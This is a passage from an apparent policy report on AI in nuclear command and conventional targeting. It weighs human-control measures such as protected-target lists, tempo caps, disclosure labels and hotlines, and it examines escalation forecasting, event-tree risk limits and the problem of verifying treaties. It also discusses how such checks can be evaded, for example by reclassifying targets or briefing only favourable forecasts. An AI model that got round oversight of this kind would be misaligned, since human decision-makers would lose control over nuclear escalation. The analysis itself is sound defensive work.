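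Nuclear powers have also resisted rules written by other countries. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of NC3. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against, although the last three had promised something close to it in 2022, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). More recently, 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from their meeting, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), an Indian news report in Telugu.

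### Limits built into the software

A list of protected targets is the most direct remedy for a planner who gives escalation too little weight. In the strait, intelligence agencies and STRATCOM's specialists would compile the list, and the targeting software would not assign a weapon to anything on it unless the president or the defence secretary lifted the block. Kimball wants nuclear powers to discuss a more ambitious version, automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, though these would work only if the software could identify such actions.

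A no-strike list can't protect a site that nobody has put on it. Limits on where strikes are allowed can protect some of these sites. A ban on strikes more than 50 km inland, for example, would protect an undiscovered missile garrison there, but not a bunker on the coast. Under a stricter rule, the software would hold back strikes on any radar, bunker or missile launcher until a named analyst certified that someone had checked it for a nuclear link. If 24 of the 60 targets in an hour were of these types and half of those 24 lacked a certificate, 12 strikes would wait and 48 would go ahead.

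The analysts could still look and find nothing, and a commander who was losing ships would press them to certify faster. The coastal state might also notice which sites never get hit and park its anti-ship missiles beside them.

Expiry dates on orders would limit how long staff work from guidance that no longer reflects what the president wants. After a set time, the software would stop proposing strikes under an order until the defence secretary's office renewed it. If the president's aims change at a random moment, staff would work from old guidance for an average of 24 hours with a two-day expiry, and 12 hours with a one-day expiry. At 60 strikes an hour, that is 1,440 strikes compared with 720. Expiry dates would not help if a tired official renewed every order without reading it. Orders to defend the convoys would have to be exempt, because a missed renewal could leave the ships unprotected.

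Klare and Liang, in their Arms Control Association paper, propose a similar rule for individual weapons. They want binding international rules that require constant human oversight of autonomous weapons and the automatic deactivation of any that lose radio contact with their controllers. This would stop an attack when contact is lost, whereas pre-delegation can permit one. It would also give opponents a reason to jam signals, because they could disable a whole swarm that way. Armed forces are already under pressure to build weapons that keep operating without a signal. Ukraine's security service said that drones in Operation Spider's Web used AI to keep flying when they lost theirs.

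### Review, tempo and disclosure

Software limits guard only against dangers that someone foresaw. For the rest, a headquarters needs people whose job is to ask how the opponent will interpret the campaign. A separate escalation team would include specialists on the coastal state's nuclear forces and report to the defence secretary instead of the strait commander. It would keep a running total of the risk and could halt one strike or all strikes on a type of target, though the commander could appeal to the president. General Shoup could object to SIOP-62 but had no power to halt it.

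The team could be overwhelmed, like the three officers facing 60 proposals an hour, and it could rely on the same incomplete files as the targeting staff. Even if it were good at its job, most of its halts would be unnecessary. Suppose that for every 1,000 targets, two have a hidden nuclear link and the team halts 20 strikes, usually including the two dangerous ones. At least 18 of the 20 halted strikes would have had no such link, and the commander would have grounds to call the team a nuisance.

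A limit on tempo, set by the president and enforced by the software, would keep the number of strikes within what the reviewers can handle. A single limit for all targets would be needlessly restrictive, because strikes on speedboats are not expected to cause a nuclear crisis. The president could leave strikes on boats unlimited but allow only two strikes a day on radars or command posts, at least six hours apart. A six-hour pause after the bunker strike might have given someone time to ask why missile launchers were driving out of a garrison at night.

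A daily limit lets mobile targets escape and gives the coastal state time to recover. A staff could also evade the limit by classifying a command post as a supply depot. Even two strikes a day add up to 60 in a month, so the president would also need to limit the total.

Disclosure is meant to address Shanahan's concern that leaders may not know AI has shaped the advice they receive. Every briefing would include a statement listing which judgments came from a model, which files the model couldn't open and which plans it had ranked too low to show. Given the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found, the statement should also include how often the model changed its answer when asked again. A staff officer would sign each statement, and inspectors would check a sample.

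Labels on AI-generated text lose their value if they appear on everything. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that word processors already use AI to suggest how to finish a phrase, and that staff in nuclear commands almost certainly use this feature. A sensible rule would require labels only on claims that would change the decision if they were wrong. Even then, an analyst who rewrites a model's paragraph may forget where it came from.

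### Warning systems, release systems and hotlines

Klare and Liang also want nuclear powers to separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use. A person would have to read the early-warning system's output and enter it in the authorisation system, so a false alarm couldn't reach the second system automatically.

In November 1979 an American command computer reported a Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have concluded the attack was real, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond that data to identify the false alarm. A modern system that could also check which tapes were running might avoid this mistake, but its designers would have to anticipate the need for that check.

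Operators at the warning centre would maintain the separation. It would fail if they merely copied the machine's conclusion, or if leaders had too little time for anyone to question that conclusion. The separation also applies only to nuclear systems. It could keep a false picture from leading the coastal state to launch, but the strait commander's software would still rank the bunker first.

Hotlines help states communicate after a mistake. Moscow and Washington have had one since 1963, and a 2013 agreement added a link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues suggest dedicated lines for operations that involve AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. Duty officers would run them and bring in leaders when necessary. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for open channels and ways to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, so the idea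 has some high-level support.

The caller has to know that there is something to explain. After the bunker strike, the commander's staff believes it has hit an anti-ship headquarters and sees no reason to call. The coastal state would have to ask, which might reveal the bunker's nuclear role.

Its leaders also have to believe the answer they get over the hotline. Suppose they think there is an 11% chance that the attacker plans to disarm them. If an attacker with such a plan is 90% as likely to deny it as one without, a denial lowers their estimate only to 10%. A 12-hour halt in the bombing is more convincing because it would give the launchers time to hide. If an attacker with such a plan is only a fifth as likely to halt as one without, the estimate falls to about 2%. A hotline therefore works best when the person answering it can also stop the strikes.

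### The case for forecasting escalation with AI

AI might also help planners estimate the number they most need, the chance that a strike will bring a nuclear reply. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation proposes that the Pentagon build models for this purpose. The models would represent how Chinese leaders make decisions, with profiles of individual leaders, China's presumed aims, the forces on all sides and how much each side thinks is at stake.

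Peters imagines that the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance that China replies with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

The two nuclear outcomes have a combined probability of 12%, which a commander who reads only the most likely outcome could miss. The four figures add up to 100%, so no probability is left for a nuclear alert or the dispersal of missile launchers, the smaller steps that worry Acton and colleagues.

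Peters suggests a second use, after China has used a nuclear weapon and the president has ordered a nuclear reply. The commander could ask a model which option was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response. People would still choose the targets and make the decisions, using the forecast as one input. Peters argues that if models can predict an opponent's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

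Lin also thinks the debate dwells too much on AI's dangers. In February 2025 Lin used a chatbot to search for recent work on AI and nuclear weapons, and found several hundred items that were mostly negative. This is weak evidence, because Lin's description of the mood leaves out articles by or about the US military, which are probably the most favourable. But Lin's argument doesn't depend on the search. Many uses fall between letting a computer decide on nuclear war, which is absurd, and using a word processor, which is harmless, and these need to be judged one by one. For example, AI could predict which missile part is about to fail, or flag a worrying change in someone who has access to nuclear weapons.

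Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky. The table applies them to the forecasting model that Peters wants.

| Lin's condition | Does the forecasting model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Mistakes would do little harm | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Partly, since some sell political forecasts |
| People have time to review the output | Before a war, yes; during one, perhaps not |
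| People can compare the output with the truth | Not for nuclear replies |
| Everything else works without it | Yes, if staffs keep their own experts |
| Something limits the harm if it fails | Yes, if a forecast can delay a strike but never approve one |

Lin considers it inherently risky to have AI judge an opponent's intent. So although both writers want a less fearful debate, Lin's conditions only partly support Peters's proposal.

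### Could anyone check the 12%?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Researchers would need 24 comparable attacks in a row without a nuclear reply to show, at the usual 95% level, that 12% was too high. They would need about 150 to show that the 2% chance of a strike on Hawaii was too high. They have no comparable attacks to study, because no nuclear power has ever destroyed another's major naval base.

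They could test the rest of the forecast. Governments respond to exercises, sanctions, arms sales and border clashes every month, and a model could predict those responses. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 68% forecast scores about 0.10 if the event occurs and 0.46 if it doesn't. Over several hundred forecasts, the scores would show whether the model was better than the Pentagon's own analysts. They wouldn't show whether a model that can predict responses to sanctions can also predict what leaders do when their nuclear forces are under attack. Past crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, are a poor substitute because a language model's training data already includes how they ended.

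A planner could still learn something from an untested forecast. Suppose the president would accept at most a 1% chance of a nuclear reply in return for destroying the base. A forecast of 12% rules out the attack even if it is ten times too high. But a forecast of 0.5% doesn't justify the attack, because if it is ten times too low, the real risk is 5%. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to stop and ask the president, but planners should still make the other checks when the forecast is low.

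The planner could also change one assumption at a time. If the forecast jumped from 3% to 12% when the staff told the model that missile submarines used the base, they would know to check that fact first. If the answer ranged from 1% to 20% when the staff reworded the question, the model's forecasts on this subject would be of little use, however precise each one looked.

The greatest danger is that a targeting staff reports only the forecast it wants. For example, an officer could run the model ten times and brief only the lowest result. Someone outside that staff should run the model, save every result and give the president the range.

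### Four approaches to managing the risk

The SIPRI researchers mainly want agreements between states. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which might have to cover all dual-capable platforms because a state could otherwise claim its system was conventional. They doubt that states will accept wide bans on useful technology, so they also suggest rules of conduct modelled on two Soviet-American agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. Similar rules could cover how autonomous submarines behave near another country's missile submarines.

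Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that nuclear powers could keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year, with or without a human in the loop. They borrow this approach from the regulation of nuclear power stations. By 1986 the American regulator had set a goal of keeping each reactor's chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million per year, and it later gave companies more freedom in how they met such goals.

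To estimate that risk, analysts would draw an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might catch it. Suppose an AI warning system reports a nonexistent threat once a year, automatic checks miss one in 100 of these errors, operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 1,000 of the rest. The chance that leaders act on a false warning is then one in ten million a year. If automation bias makes operators miss one in ten instead, the risk is ten times higher, even though a human is still in the loop. The best argument for this method is that it shows that having a human in the loop matters less than how often that human catches mistakes.

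Nobody has measured how often leaders act on false warnings in the way that reactor engineers can measure how often a valve sticks. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. An accidental launch is also not the main danger in the strait, so an event tree for the bunker would have to include the coastal state's deliberate reply, which raises the problem of the untested 12% again.

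In a paper on the risk, Saltini considers the model's weaknesses together with where it is used and how much human control and backup surrounds it. Saltini also warns that AI in conventional or intelligence systems, not just nuclear ones, can affect nuclear decisions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* is the most practical of the proposals. It would have STRATCOM and other American agencies write a common set of tests for AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of warheads. Testers would measure how often a model produces made-up information, attack it as a hacker would, and test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, would also join the council that oversees nuclear weapons programmes. But the tests wouldn't cover a conventional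 targeting system such as Maven, which could do the damage in the strait.

| Proposal | Would it catch an approved strike on the bunker? | Could another state verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI's rules of conduct | Only if they cover shared command posts | Often, by watching what forces do |
| Saltini and Pan's limit on accidental launch | Only if the event tree includes the opponent's reply | No |
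| Federation of American Scientists' tests | No | No |
| Arms Control Association's separation of warning and release | No | No |
| Arms Control Association's shut-off for lost weapons | No, since the missile was under control | Rarely, perhaps from a captured weapon |

### What states have adopted and what others can check

States have mostly adopted general principles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That principle is a statement of policy and doesn't cover the advice behind those decisions. The United States reviewed its nuclear safeguards in 2022, and Su and colleagues want any future review to examine AI failures. There is no public sign that any nuclear power has accepted a numerical limit on accidental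 launch, a dedicated AI hotline or a binding shut-off rule. Armed forces may already use some of the software limits but have little reason to publish them.

Verification is the main obstacle to going further by treaty. In past arms control, governments could use satellites to count missile silos and watch submarines being built. Lin argues that limits on military AI would be fundamentally unverifiable, because development happens indoors and a government could easily disguise what a program is for. Even inspectors inside the building would need to see the code running. Saltini and Pan also say that promises of human control are hard to verify, and offer their numerical goal as a more practical alternative. But a foreign government couldn't check an event tree either without learning how the other side's nuclear command works.

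Low trust makes limits on AI harder to agree. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, sees little incentive for the United States or China to restrict its own capabilities if it doubts that the other will do the same. WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* quotes her on the "joint guardrails" for AI that Trump announced after Shenzhen without giving details.

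Many of the safeguards don't need a treaty. Lin points out that a state can reduce the risks from its own AI through self-restraint. If the strait commander's software is less likely to direct a strike at a nuclear command post, the president is safer whether or not the coastal state adopts a similar rule. This restraint will slow the campaign, and the commander will notice the delay every day, but nobody will be able to identify a nuclear crisis that it prevented.

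States can also make promises about targets instead of software. If two nuclear powers agreed not to attack each other's early-warning radars and satellites, each could check compliance by counting its own losses, regardless of whether an officer or a program had chosen the targets. They could check only after an attack, but if a week of heavy bombing spared every warning radar, the coastal state's leaders would learn something about the other side's aims. Such a promise is harder to make for the bunker, because the coastal state would first have to reveal what the buried cable was for.
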